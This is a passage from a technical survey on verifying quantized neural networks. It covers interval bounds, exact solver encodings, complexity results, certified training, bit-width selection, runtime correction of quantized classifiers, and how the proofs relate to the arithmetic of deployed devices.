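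Scaling by M, rounding and clipping are monotone (a larger input never gives a smaller output), so it is enough to apply them to the two ends of the range. This adds no looseness, whereas linear bounds do because they must enclose the rounding function's staircase graph in a strip. The same method works for any monotone activation function, such as the sigmoid.

As an example, store the inputs of the six-weight network in units of 1/32 and the weights in units of 1/8. The input region becomes q1 from 29 to 35 and q2 from 13 to 19, which is 49 possible inputs. With M = 1/8, the bounds are:

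| Quantity | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sum inside h1 | 5 q1 − 3 q2 | [88, 136] |
| h1 | sum / 8, rounded down | [11, 17] |
| Sum inside h2 | −2 q1 + 7 q2 | [21, 75] |
| h2 | sum / 8, rounded down | [2, 9] |
| Margin | 9 h1 − 6 h2 | [45, 141] |

The margin is in units of 1/256, so its lowest value is 0.176 on the original scale. This is a little higher than 0.155, partly because the grid points don't quite reach the ends of the region and partly because rounding down lowers h2 at the worst input.

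Clipping also limits how far the ranges can grow with depth. With 6-bit activations, no neuron's range can be wider than [0, 63], however loose the bound on its sum. But if every neuron in a layer has the range [0, 63], the ranges contain no information about the input, so clipping doesn't make the proof succeed.

For a classifier, Lechner and colleagues accept the proof if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. Folding the subtraction of one score from another into the last layer, as in the example, gives tighter bounds.

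### A search that always ends

Interval bounds can still be too loose when neurons share inputs. Suppose the last weight in the integer example is +6 instead of −6, and we want to prove that the output 9 h1 + 6 h2 never falls below 120. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only 9 · 11 + 6 · 2 = 111, so the proof fails even though the lowest output over the 49 inputs is 135.

Lechner and colleagues turn the interval bounds into a complete procedure by splitting the input region:

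1. Put the whole input box on a list.
2. Take a box from the list and propagate intervals through the network. If they prove the claim for this box, discard it.
3. If they don't, run a gradient-based attack restricted to the box. If the attack finds a violation, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, split the box in two along its widest side and put both parts on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the claim holds for every input. In the example, this takes two splits:

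| q1 | q2 | Lower bound on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–35 | 13–19 | 111 | split q1 |
| 33–35 | 13–19 | 129 | proved |
| 29–32 | 13–19 | 117 | split q2 |
| 29–32 | 13–16 | 126 | proved |
| 29–32 | 17–19 | 135 | proved |

The search must end because a quantized network accepts only finitely many inputs. Each split divides a box of n inputs into two boxes of a and b inputs, where a + b = n. The termination proof uses the sum of the squared box sizes, which falls at every split because a² + b² is less than (a + b)². In the worst case, the boxes shrink to single inputs. A single input has no width, so its bounds equal the network's actual scores, which determine the answer.

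This argument has a small gap when two classes tie. Lechner and colleagues break ties in favour of the class with the lower index, but their test for a proof requires the correct class to win strictly. At a single input where the correct class wins only by the tie-break, the test fails, no attack exists, and the input cannot be split further. Accepting such ties in the test closes the gap.

Real-valued networks don't have this guarantee, because a box of real numbers can be halved forever. Take a network with one input x in [0, 1], hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 1), and output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1. The output is zero for every x in this range, so the claim that it is never negative is true. But on a box [l, u], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of l − u. After k halvings this is −2^(−k), which is negative for every k, so the proof never succeeds. On a finite grid, halving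 eventually produces boxes with l = u, where the bound is zero and the proof succeeds.

Such failures are borderline cases. If the true margin stays above some positive number throughout the region, interval bounds on small enough boxes will prove that it is positive over the real numbers too. But the verifier can't determine in advance whether a case is borderline or just needs more splits.

### Running every input

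For networks with few inputs, a finite grid also allows a simpler complete method, which is to run the network on every grid point in the region. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and QEBVerif's benchmark stores each one in 8 bits. A box of radius 26 then contains 53^5, or about 418 million, grid points. Each run takes about 13,000 multiplications, so the whole box takes about 5.4 trillion multiplications. An accelerator chip that performs ten trillion per second would take about half a second. At that rate, even the full domain of 2^40 points would take about 24 minutes. Both times assume full use of the chip, which is rare with layers this small.

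The same enumeration can determine whether an error bound holds, by running both networks on every input and comparing the scores. This would take far less time than covering the box with small boxes and bounding each one, which was estimated at ten hours in the previous section. It works only if the deployed device receives 8-bit inputs, and it is infeasible for images.

### How much splitting helped

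Splitting made little difference in Lechner and colleagues' experiments on images. They compared the full procedure with a version that computes the interval bounds once, runs the attack once and never splits. Both had 20 seconds per image. The table gives the share of test images that remained undecided.

| | Digits, radius 1 | Digits, radius 4 | Clothing, radius 1 | Clothing, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
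| Without splitting | 0.35% | 3.51% | 3.96% | 19.23% |
| With splitting | 0.35% | 3.47% | 3.93% | 18.51% |

In the hardest setting, Fashion-MNIST clothing images at radius 4, splitting settled another 0.72% of the images. The networks were 8-bit and convolutional, and the one for digits has about three million weights in its convolutional layers alone. The bounds worked well on networks of this size because Lechner and colleagues had trained the networks to keep the intervals narrow. They attribute most of the gain to this training rather than to the search.

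Splitting did so little because the images have so many pixels. Halving the range of one pixel out of 784 barely narrows the output bounds. At radius 4, a pixel can take up to nine values, so fixing ten pixels to single values can take up to 9^10 boxes, about 3.5 billion. The termination guarantee therefore has almost no practical value for images.

Every step of the procedure runs on a graphics processor, which is a practical advantage over solver-based methods, which run their main computation on a conventional processor. Propagating intervals takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and the attack is ordinary gradient descent.

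### Satisfiability solving

A verifier can also use a solver to search for a counterexample. It encodes the conditions that the input lies in the region, that every neuron has the value the network computes, and that the output violates the claim. The solver then either finds values that meet all the conditions, which are a counterexample, or proves that none exist.

Giacobbe and colleagues encoded these conditions in bit-vector logic, in which every number is a fixed-length string of bits. The solver translates the arithmetic into a large Boolean circuit and searches for bits that make its output true. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić kept this approach and made the formula smaller.

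Their first change uses interval bounds to remove cases that can't occur. For instance, if a neuron's sum is always positive, the formula doesn't need a branch for negative sums. The second change gives each number only as many bits as its range requires. By default, a sum over 784 inputs in a 6-bit network gets 23 bits. A sum between 88 and 136, like the one inside h1, fits in 9 bits. The third change reuses multiplications. If the formula already contains 3x, shifting that result one bit to the left gives 6x.

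The test network was a 6-bit digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 52,650 parameters. At radius 1, the new encoding settled all 99 images tested, while the old encoding settled 92 with the same solver. At radius 4, the new encoding settled 54 of 97 images and the old one settled one. Excluding images that reached the time limit, the median time per image fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, and the mean from 3,931 to 90. The comparison probably understates the speedup, because the old encoding settled hardly any images beyond radius 2 and its times therefore come mostly from easier problems.

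Nearly all of the exact method's speedup came from using interval bounds to remove impossible cases, although these bounds are too loose to finish the proof on their own. Over all four radii, the full method settled 318 of 391 images. Without this step it settled only 88, while leaving out either of the other two changes lowered the total by no more than three.

### Integer programming

Integer linear programming looks for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Sums are linear already, so the difficulty lies in rounding and clipping. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, represent them with one yes-or-no variable for each value that a neuron can take. In the integer example, h1 lies between 11 and 17, so it needs seven variables v11 to v17, each 0 or 1:

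v11 + v12 + … + v17 = 1

h1 = 11 v11 + 12 v12 + … + 17 v17

11 v11 + … + 17 v17 ≤ (5 q1 − 3 q2) / 8 < 12 v11 + … + 18 v17

The first line selects exactly one value, the second assigns it to h1, and the third ensures that the sum rounds to it. (The original version rounds to nearest, which moves the thresholds by a half.) Every neuron needs four constraints, but the number of variables depends on the bit width. Without interval bounds, a 6-bit activation needs 64 variables and a 10-bit activation needs 1,024.

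In experiments on networks with 64 to 100 hidden neurons and 4 to 10 bits, QVIP was about a hundred times faster than the bit-vector method of Henzinger and colleagues, and it could handle radii of up to 30. QVIP tries different radii to find the largest one at which an image is still provably safe. These networks came from quantization-aware training, and more bits could greatly improve their robustness while their accuracy stayed similar. Giacobbe and colleagues found their irregular pattern across bit widths in networks quantized after training.

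Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, avoid the long list of variables. They use a single integer variable for the rounded value, whatever the bit width. For h1 in the example, two inequalities are enough:

8 h1 ≤ 5 q1 − 3 q2 ≤ 8 h1 + 7

The sum is always a whole number, so the upper limit can be 7 instead of "less than 8". The encoding then clips with one maximum and one minimum, each using two binary variables to select its argument. ReLU's only effect is to raise the lower clipping limit, so the encoding merges it with the clipping.

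This was also the first exact method to model PyTorch's quantization scheme. Earlier tools assumed simpler formats in which every scale is a power of two. PyTorch allows any scale, gives each layer's inputs and outputs their own zero points, and can give the weights into each neuron their own scale.

Their tool, EQV, calls the integer-programming solver only when two faster methods have failed. It first computes linear bounds on every neuron, which sometimes prove the claim and otherwise shrink the integer program. It then searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack that passes gradients through the rounding, as in the straight-through estimator.

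The bounds help most at small radii. With a limit of five minutes per image, the solver alone timed out on 97 of 100 images at radius 4 for a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. Adding the bounds reduced this to 16. For a small convolutional network, the total time for 100 images fell from 28,235 seconds to 222. At larger radii the bounds become too loose to help. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons and radius 12, adding them increased the timeouts from 31 to 36. The attack is more useful there, because more images have counterexamples. At radius 16 on the same network, it cut the timeouts from 60 to 15.

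With 30 minutes per image, the full tool got the results below. Each cell gives the percentages of images proved robust, successfully attacked and left undecided.

| Hidden layers | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
| 2 of 100 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 5 / 16 | 36 / 27 / 37 | 7 / 59 / 34 |
| 2 of 256 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 | 6 / 22 / 72 | 1 / 50 / 49 |
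| 2 of 512 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 1 / 7 / 92 | 0 / 22 / 78 |

For the largest network, which has about 670,000 weights, the tool settles 89% of images at radius 4 but only 18% at radius 8. An image is hardest to settle when the radius is close to the largest at which it is safe, because there the bounds are too loose for a proof and counterexamples are rare or absent. Running the solver on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%, and raising the time limit from five minutes to 30 let the tool settle only a few more images.

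Huang and colleagues also ran QVIP on networks of the same shape. With 100 hidden neurons and radius 4, QVIP took 11,751 seconds for 100 images and timed out on 30, while their integer program alone took 332 seconds and settled all 100. They offer this comparison only for reference, because QVIP can't read PyTorch's format and so ran on networks with somewhat different weights. It still suggests that one integer variable per neuron works better than many yes-or-no variables.

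### QEBVerif's exact stage

The exact solver that QEBVerif falls back on checks a different claim, that the error between the original and the quantized network stays within a given bound. Zhang and colleagues put both networks into a single problem with a shared input. The original network computes with real numbers, so the problem mixes real and integer variables.

A counterexample is an input where the two scores differ by at least e in either direction. If d is the difference, this means |d| ≥ e. The absolute value isn't linear, but it equals 2η − d, where η = max(d, 0), and a maximum can be encoded with one binary variable. The last condition is therefore 2η − d ≥ e.

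Zhang and colleagues also give the solver the difference interval that the earlier analysis computed for each hidden neuron. The encodings of the two networks already imply these intervals, and adding them makes the problem larger. But they help considerably on hard tasks, because the solver can rule out combinations of values without deriving the limits itself.

The solver could use up to 24 threads and one hour per task. The full set of benchmark networks has 310 to 4,890 neurons per network, counting inputs and outputs, and uses 4 to 10 bits. The solver's benchmark left out the largest network.

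### How hard is exact verification?

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check, and most researchers believe PSPACE is larger. Verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete, so quantization seemed to make verification harder.

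*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* shows that this reading is too broad. It distinguishes networks that are already quantized from "dynamically quantized" ones, where the verifier receives the original weights and a description of the target number format. It also distinguishes linear specifications, which compare weighted sums of inputs or outputs with constants, from bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual bits.

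| Network | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantized, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantized, floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantized, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is a still larger class, like NP but with proofs that may be exponentially long. It remains open whether verification with general floating-point formats is harder than PSPACE.

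The problem for an already quantized network is in NP because a counterexample is a list of low-precision numbers that anyone can check by running the network once. This argument can fail for dynamic quantization, where the problem gives the bit width as a number. A width of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but a single value of that width takes a million bits. A counterexample can therefore be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. Henzinger and colleagues' hardness proof depends on this, using values so long that each one stores a complete truth table.

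The 2026 paper attributes the rise in complexity to PSPACE to the richer specification language rather than to quantization. Its results suggest that the language isn't enough by itself, since verifying already quantized networks against bit-vector specifications stays in NP. The bit width must also be part of the problem's input. Neither condition is typical in practice, where the format has 4 or 8 bits and robustness is a set of linear comparisons between class scores. For such claims, quantized verification is in the same complexity class as verification over the real numbers.

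NP-completeness means that the problem is as hard as any in NP, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. It doesn't establish how long exact verification has to take. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but a certificate has to prove that the network has no counterexample, and no known proof method keeps such proofs short for all networks.

Problems in the same complexity class can still differ in difficulty in practice. Huang and colleagues compared four quantized networks with their originals and found more undecided cases for the quantized ones. The staircase shape of the activations is one likely reason. Henzinger and colleagues point out that linear programming works well for the two straight pieces of a ReLU but becomes very inefficient when a function has many small steps.

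In the same comparison, the original networks resisted attacks better than the quantized ones at small radii but worse at large radii. However, the comparison counts every undecided image as having resisted, so part of the quantized networks' advantage at large radii may come from attacks that the tool failed to find.

### Statistical guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing scales to larger networks by giving up certainty. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the class the network predicts most often. If that class wins by a wide enough margin, it also wins for every input within a certain distance of the original. Computing the exact vote shares would require infinitely many copies, so the method estimates them from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

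*Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) adapts this to networks that run entirely on integers. The method needs no bounds on individual neurons, so depth and width don't loosen the result. Lechner and colleagues point out that the guarantee is statistical, so it isn't a proof, and that it covers only changes measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes.

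Smoothing guarantees are awkward to compare directly with the other methods because they use Euclidean distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit image by 4 grey levels gives a distance of 4 · √784 = 112. A smoothing guarantee would therefore need a radius of 112 to cover every image in the box covered by an interval proof at radius 4. It would then also cover many images outside the box, such as one with a single pixel changed by 100 levels.

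The guarantee also applies to the vote over many noisy copies of an input, not to a single run of the quantized network. A device that relies on the guarantee therefore has to run the network many times for every input, which uses up much of the computation that quantization was meant to save.

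## Choosing, training or correcting a network so that the proof succeeds

When a proof fails, a developer can train a new network whose bounds stay narrow, choose the quantized weights or bit widths so that the proof succeeds, or keep the quantized network and correct its answers while it runs.

### Training on the bounds

An interval proof can fail on a robust network because interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation between neurons that share inputs. A proof can succeed with a tighter verifier or with a network in which this cancellation matters less.

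Lechner and colleagues train for this directly. Each training step propagates an input interval through the quantized network and computes the loss from the resulting score bounds. For an image of class c, the loss is

L = Σ_{i≠c} max(0, upper_i − lower_c)

where upper_i is the upper bound on the score of class i and lower_c the lower bound on the score of the correct class. Each rival class adds the amount by which its upper bound exceeds the correct class's lower bound. Once the proof succeeds with room to spare, the loss is zero. The backward pass uses the straight-through estimator.

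For example, on the six-weight network with a rounding step of 0.25, the lower bound on the margin is −0.131, so the loss is 0.131. Training keeps the unrounded weights and rounds them on every forward pass. The lower bound occurs at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.6, and its slope with respect to the first weight is 0.9 if rounding is ignored. A gradient step of size 0.03 therefore raises this weight from 0.6 to 0.627. This crosses the rounding threshold of 0.625, so the rounded value changes from 0.5 to 0.75. The other five weights also move, but none crosses a threshold. The new lower bound is 0.094, so the proof succeeds.

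In a large untrained network, wide input intervals would produce bounds too loose to learn from, so Lechner and colleagues first train for 5,000 steps without intervals, then gradually widen the input interval from radius 0 to 4. Earlier work on real-valued networks had found that gradual widening stabilizes this kind of training. The full run takes five million steps with 512 images each, or about 43,000 passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images.

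The table compares the resulting 8-bit networks with the best earlier results, which Henzinger and colleagues obtained with their exact solver. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class everywhere in the region.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Exact solver, no interval training | 97.1% | 99% | 53% |
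| MNIST | Interval training | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Exact solver, no interval training | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Interval training | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The solver's figures come from smaller, 6-bit networks and only part of the test set, which is why 99% certified accuracy can exceed 97.1% ordinary accuracy. The comparison still favours training, because a method that needs little computation proves more about a network trained for it than an exact method proves about a network that was not. Using the larger network also does not reduce ordinary accuracy.

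### Why the method failed on colour images

On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same approach gave either accuracy or certificates, depending on the weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step.

| Weight decay | Accuracy | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

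Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to clipping. Suppose an 8-bit activation can range from 0 to 255, and the bounds on its sum, after scaling, are −400 and 900. Clipping turns them into 0 and 255. A small change to the weights moves the original bounds but not the clipped ones, so the gradient through this neuron is zero. The straight-through estimator doesn't fix this, because it ignores rounding but not clipping. In a real-valued ReLU network, the upper bound of 900 would pass through unchanged and still carry a gradient.

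On actual images the same neuron may stay well inside its range, so the network can still classify accurately after training on its bounds has stopped. The network in the last row of the table probably kept the accuracy it had gained while the intervals were narrow. Stronger weight decay keeps the bounds inside the grid but makes the network much less accurate. As in the last row, larger models on all three datasets had high accuracy but no certificates. Lechner and colleagues suggest adapting the quantization range to the bounds instead of to the activations on real data.

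This line of work has had few successors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, still listed it as the only quantization-aware training method with a robustness guarantee. *ARQ* (2024), a paper on mixed-precision quantization, points to the heavy computation that certification requires. Many deterministic methods had run only on small networks and datasets, and developers had applied randomized smoothing only after quantization.

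### Keeping the quantized weights close to the originals

Weng and colleagues start from a trained network and search for quantized weights with a low training loss, under the constraint that no weight in layer k moves more than ε_k from its original value. Each layer's certified radius differs from image to image, so they compute it for 100 training images and set ε_k to a percentile of those radii, usually the median.

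Gradient descent can't directly train weights that must stay on a grid, so the method keeps two copies of them. One copy can take any value within the limits and is adjusted to reduce the loss, while the other stays on the grid. The algorithm updates the two copies and the rounding step in turn, with a penalty that pulls the copies together. This scheme is called the alternating direction method of multipliers.

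For an 8-layer network on the SVHN house numbers, the constraint raised test accuracy after quantization by about 10 percentage points, to nearly its level before quantization. The choice of percentile hardly mattered. For a 6-layer network at 6 bits, the smallest of the 100 radii gave 83.4% accuracy and the largest gave 83.0%. Only much looser limits reduced accuracy, which fell to 76.1% at ten times the largest radius.

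Although the constraint is derived from certified radii, it does not certify the quantized network. When the limit is the median radius, it exceeds the certified radius of half of the 100 images. Using the smallest radius instead would cover only those 100 images, and it would still assume that only one layer changes, while quantization changes all of them.

The quantized weights also probably didn't satisfy the constraint. In the 10-layer SVHN network, the certified radius three layers before the output was 0.000004. A 4-bit grid in this scheme has nine values per layer, and a trained layer's weights can't all lie that close to nine evenly spaced values. If the 8-layer network had similar radii, the limits applied only to the free copy, and the two copies never fully matched. The gain in accuracy would then come from a pull towards the original weights, which would be useful but doesn't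 require a certified radius.

### Choosing bit widths layer by layer

Quadapter, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the original network and searches for the smallest bit width in each layer that provably preserves a property. It quantizes weights and biases but not activations, and works in two passes.

1. The backward pass starts from the set of acceptable outputs. For each layer, it finds a region of values from which the rest of the original network always reaches that set.
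2. The forward pass quantizes one layer at a time, starting with few bits. It accepts the first bit width for which the bounds on that layer's values stay inside the region.

The exact region would take too long to compute, so Quadapter uses a simpler region inside it. It takes the original network's bounds on each neuron in the layer and widens the interval between them by χ times half its width, with the same χ for the whole layer. A mixed-integer solver then finds the largest χ that is still safe.

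The six-weight network has only one hidden layer, and plain intervals can replace Quadapter's linear bounds. The hidden values lie in [0.30, 0.50] and [0.03, 0.27]. Extending each interval at both ends by χ times its half-width lowers the smallest possible margin to 0.141 − 0.194χ, which stays positive for χ up to almost 0.727. At that limit, the sum inside h1 may range over [0.227, 0.573] and the sum inside h2 over [−0.057, 0.357].

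With a step of 0.5 or 0.25, the quantized sum inside h1 lies in [0.15, 0.35], which leaves its region. With a step of 0.125, the two sums lie in [0.338, 0.538] and [0.075, 0.300], and the test passes. A step of 0.5 is enough for the output layer, with a lowest margin of 0.188. The first layer therefore gets three fractional bits and the output layer gets one.

The test for the first layer was stricter than necessary. A step of 0.5 in both layers also preserves the decision, and intervals can prove it, but Quadapter would never test this combination. Soundness requires only the final check at the output, because that check covers the whole quantized network. The earlier checks only guide the search. A relaxed version of the tool therefore lets some neurons, for example 25%, leave their regions in every layer except the last.

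The experiments used 50 test images with radii from 1 to 5, giving 250 tasks per network. The researchers chose tasks for which a standard verifier had already proved the original network robust. The table shows the results for MNIST and lists the average bit widths from the first layer to the last.

| Hidden layers | Original accuracy | Strict: solved | Bits | Accuracy | Relaxed: solved | Bits | Accuracy |
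|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 97.79% | 250 | 6, 3 | 95.57% | 250 | 4, 4 | 96.59% |
| 2 of 100 | 97.63% | 248 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.11% | 249 | 5, 4, 4 | 96.35% |
| 3 of 100 | 97.39% | 175 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 95.47% | 208 | 8, 5, 4, 4 | 96.08% |
| 2 of 512 | 98.17% | 228 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.48% | 227 | 4, 4, 4 | 96.97% |

Early layers need the most bits because their regions are the smallest. Each step of the backward pass loses some of the true safe region, so in the network with three hidden layers the remaining region was sometimes too small for any format to fit. The relaxed version avoids much of this, although some of its gain may come from starting the search at two fractional bits instead of one.

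On Fashion-MNIST, the strict version lost 9 to 13 percentage points of accuracy and the relaxed one lost 1.5 to 5.6. Preserving one property doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the search can worsen any behavior the property doesn't cover. For the widest network, a single MNIST task took about 20 minutes.

Each of these solutions certifies the region around one image, but a deployed network needs one set of bit widths for all its certified regions. Taking the largest width found for each layer would not be sound, because a property can hold at one width and fail at a higher one. Instead, the forward pass would have to check every region for each candidate width.

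Quadapter also does this in an experiment on backdoors. A backdoor is a small patch that makes a network assign almost any image to a class of the attacker's choice. If a patch worked on 90% of images, it would work on all five images in a random set at least 59% of the time. The tool draws many such sets and counts how often it can prove that at least one image resists every patch of a given size and position. A high enough count rules out the backdoor, with error probabilities set to 5%. The tool then looks for bit widths that preserve all of these proofs. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels, it succeeded in 182 of 200 tasks on four small networks, using 12 to 15 bits in the first layer on average. Unlike the robustness guarantee, this one is statistical.

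### Searching and checking

The CEG4N framework chooses bit widths with a genetic algorithm, which proposes the smallest widths for which the quantized network agrees with the original on a list of inputs. A verifier then checks agreement over small input regions. If it finds a counterexample, CEG4N adds that input to the list and searches again. In an extended evaluation by Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*, CEG4N succeeded in 17 of 81 runs with the verifier ESBMC and in 33 of 81 with NNEQUIV. Every run on the MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer timed out.

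In the successful runs, the certified regions surrounded only one sample per class, and such a certificate may not preserve accuracy on other inputs. For a network that sorts wheat seeds into three species, CEG4N chose 5 bits for the first layer and 2 for the second, and proved that the quantized network agreed with the original around the three chosen samples. Test accuracy still fell from 90.5% to 69.0%.

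For another wheat network with the same regions, the search also ended at very different bit widths depending on the verifier: 12 bits per layer with ESBMC, and 4 and 3 bits with NNEQUIV. Matos and colleagues explain that ESBMC can find counterexamples that NNEQUIV misses. If any of these applied to a network that NNEQUIV had accepted, NNEQUIV would be unsound. Running both verifiers on the same final network would settle the question.

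### Correcting answers while the network runs

Correction drops the demand that the quantized network always agree with the original. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, compute in advance how confident the quantized network can be when the two disagree. For each class c, the threshold is

d_c = the largest margin that f_q gives to class c on any input that f assigns to another class

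If the quantized network chooses c with a margin above d_c, the original must choose c too. The device has already computed this margin, so the check takes almost no extra computation. By the 2e argument, d_c is at most 2e if quantization moves no score by more than e, but computing d_c directly can give a much smaller value.

In the six-weight network with step 0.25, quantization lowers the margin everywhere in the input box. Whenever the quantized network chooses the correct class, the original does too, so the threshold for that class is zero. When the quantized network chooses the other class, its margin is at most 0.131 and the original always chooses the correct class. The threshold for the other class is therefore 0.131, and the device has to correct its answer in about a quarter of the box.

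The thresholds hold for every possible input, not just for regions around test points. The tool, CoMPAQt, puts both networks into one mixed-integer problem and maximizes the margin. To keep the problem manageable, it replaces the rounding step function with a sloping strip and adds bounds on the difference between corresponding neurons. For one 16-bit network, these difference bounds lowered the threshold from 5.54 to 0.23. If the solver runs out of time, it returns a threshold that is too high, which is still sound but causes unnecessary corrections.

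#### Rising precision

The first mechanism stores several versions of the network, for example at 8, 12, 16 and 32 bits, the last being the original. Suppose the thresholds for class c are 10, 5 and 1 for the three quantized versions, and the 8-bit version chooses c with a margin of 2. This is below 10, so the original might choose a different class. It is also below 5, so the device skips the 12-bit version and runs the 16-bit one. If that version's margin exceeds its threshold, its class is sure to match the original's, and the device returns it. Otherwise, the device runs the original.

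Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested this on two datasets of personal data (for predicting income and credit default), on MNIST and on aircraft collision avoidance. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 25 for collision avoidance, and the convolutional ones had two convolutional layers. The table gives averages over the networks quantized after training, excluding those for collision avoidance.

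| Lowest precision | Test inputs above the threshold | Cost compared with the original | Cost compared with that precision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 54.7% | 4.3 times lower | 2.1 times higher |
| 12 bits | 90.4% | 3.6 times lower | 1.1 times higher |
| 16 bits | 99.2% | 2.2 times lower | 1.01 times higher |

Including networks from quantization-aware training, the average saving is a factor of 3.8. This figure is calculated, not measured. The calculation weights each multiplication by the square of its bit width, with 24 bits for the original, and counts every version that the device runs, but it leaves out memory. Storing all four versions takes 8 + 12 + 16 + 32 = 68 bits per weight, more than twice as much as the original alone, so the method suits devices that are short of power rather than memory.

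The 8-bit thresholds can be very conservative. For the fully connected MNIST network, only 14% of test images met them, although the 8-bit version agreed with the original on 98.7%. The device then ran a second version for most images, and starting at 12 bits used fewer resources overall.

The aircraft experiment shows why rare disagreements can matter. In 10,000 simulated flights of five minutes each, every decision changed the situation for the next one. The 8-bit networks strayed from the original's flight path by an average of 72,104 feet, almost 14 miles, and the 16-bit networks by 4,669 feet. With correction, the networks followed the original's path exactly, using about a sixth of its computation.

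#### An ensemble at low precision

The second mechanism trains up to three more networks with different random seeds instead of using high-precision versions. It quantizes all the networks to the same low precision and computes thresholds for each. The device runs them in turn until one clears its threshold, then returns that network's class, flagged as consistent. If none does, it returns the first network's class without the flag.

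At 8 bits, one convolutional credit network cleared its threshold on 94.8% of test inputs, and four together did so on 99.97%. The device needed fewer than 1.1 runs per input on average.

The flag guarantees only that the answer matches the unquantized version of whichever network gave it. When the second network answers, its unquantized version may give a different class from the first network's unquantized version, which is the original that the developer wanted to preserve. The flag therefore guarantees the original's class only when the first network answers.

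### What each remedy guarantees and costs

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Interval training | The correct class around each test image that passes verification | A long training run; on CIFAR-10, most of the accuracy |
| Weights near the originals | Nothing about the finished network | Retraining with the original data |
| Bit widths from safe regions | The chosen property, on the regions checked | Up to 20 minutes per region on average; extra bits in early layers; up to 13 points of accuracy |
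| Bit widths by search and check | The original's class, or scores close to it, on the regions checked | Frequent timeouts, even on small networks |
| Correction by rising precision | The original's class on every input | Up to 1.5 hours of solving per class and format; several stored versions; about twice the computation of plain 8-bit |
| Correction by ensemble | When flagged, the class chosen by one member's original | Training and storing extra networks |

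Correction by rising precision gives the broadest guarantee, but it preserves all the original network's mistakes, including its weakness to small input changes. Interval training is the only remedy in the table that makes a network more robust. Because it produces a new network, it can't help a developer who has to preserve the behaviour of an existing one.

Training can also reduce the computation needed for correction. For the convolutional credit network at 8 bits, quantization-aware training raised the share of test inputs above the threshold from 75.3% to 95.5%. The average computation needed to return the original network's class fell by almost a quarter, to about 1.2 times that of running the 8-bit network alone.

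## Matching the proof to the arithmetic of the deployed model

Most of the proofs described so far concern a mathematical network, whose sums and products are exact or follow a simple rounding rule. The deployed network runs on specific hardware and software, and its results can differ from those of the mathematical network. The size of the difference depends on how the device multiplies and adds.

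### Three ways to run a quantized network

In integer-only execution, the device also rescales each sum using integers, with a multiplication and a bit shift. For example, a scale of 0.29 can become 297/1024, so the device multiplies by 297 and drops the last ten bits. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, so a verifier can reproduce the arithmetic exactly, but it has to use the stored scale. If the sum is 100, scaling by 297/1024 and rounding down gives 29, while 296/1024 would give 28.

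Other devices add up integer products exactly but rescale the sums in floating point, which can push a value across a rounding threshold. For example, 100 times 0.29 is 29 in exact arithmetic and in single precision, but double precision gives 28.999999999999996, which rounds down to 28. The next layer then receives an activation that is off by one quantization step.

An interval proof can include this error with little extra computation. Rescaling and rounding are still monotone in floating point, so the verifier can apply the device's operations to both ends of a range. The verifier must match their precision and order, because multiplying by two scales in turn can round differently from multiplying by their product.

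With weight-only quantization, the device usually converts the stored low-bit weights back to 16-bit floating-point numbers and multiplies them by 16-bit activations. The conversion also rounds the weights. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/1024 apart, so rounding can move a weight in that range by up to 0.0005, about 1/160 of the half step of a 4-bit grid whose largest weight is 1.1. A verifier can fully account for this rounding by using the converted numbers as the network's weights. The sums are harder to handle because one output may add up thousands of products, every addition may round, and the result depends on the order of the additions.

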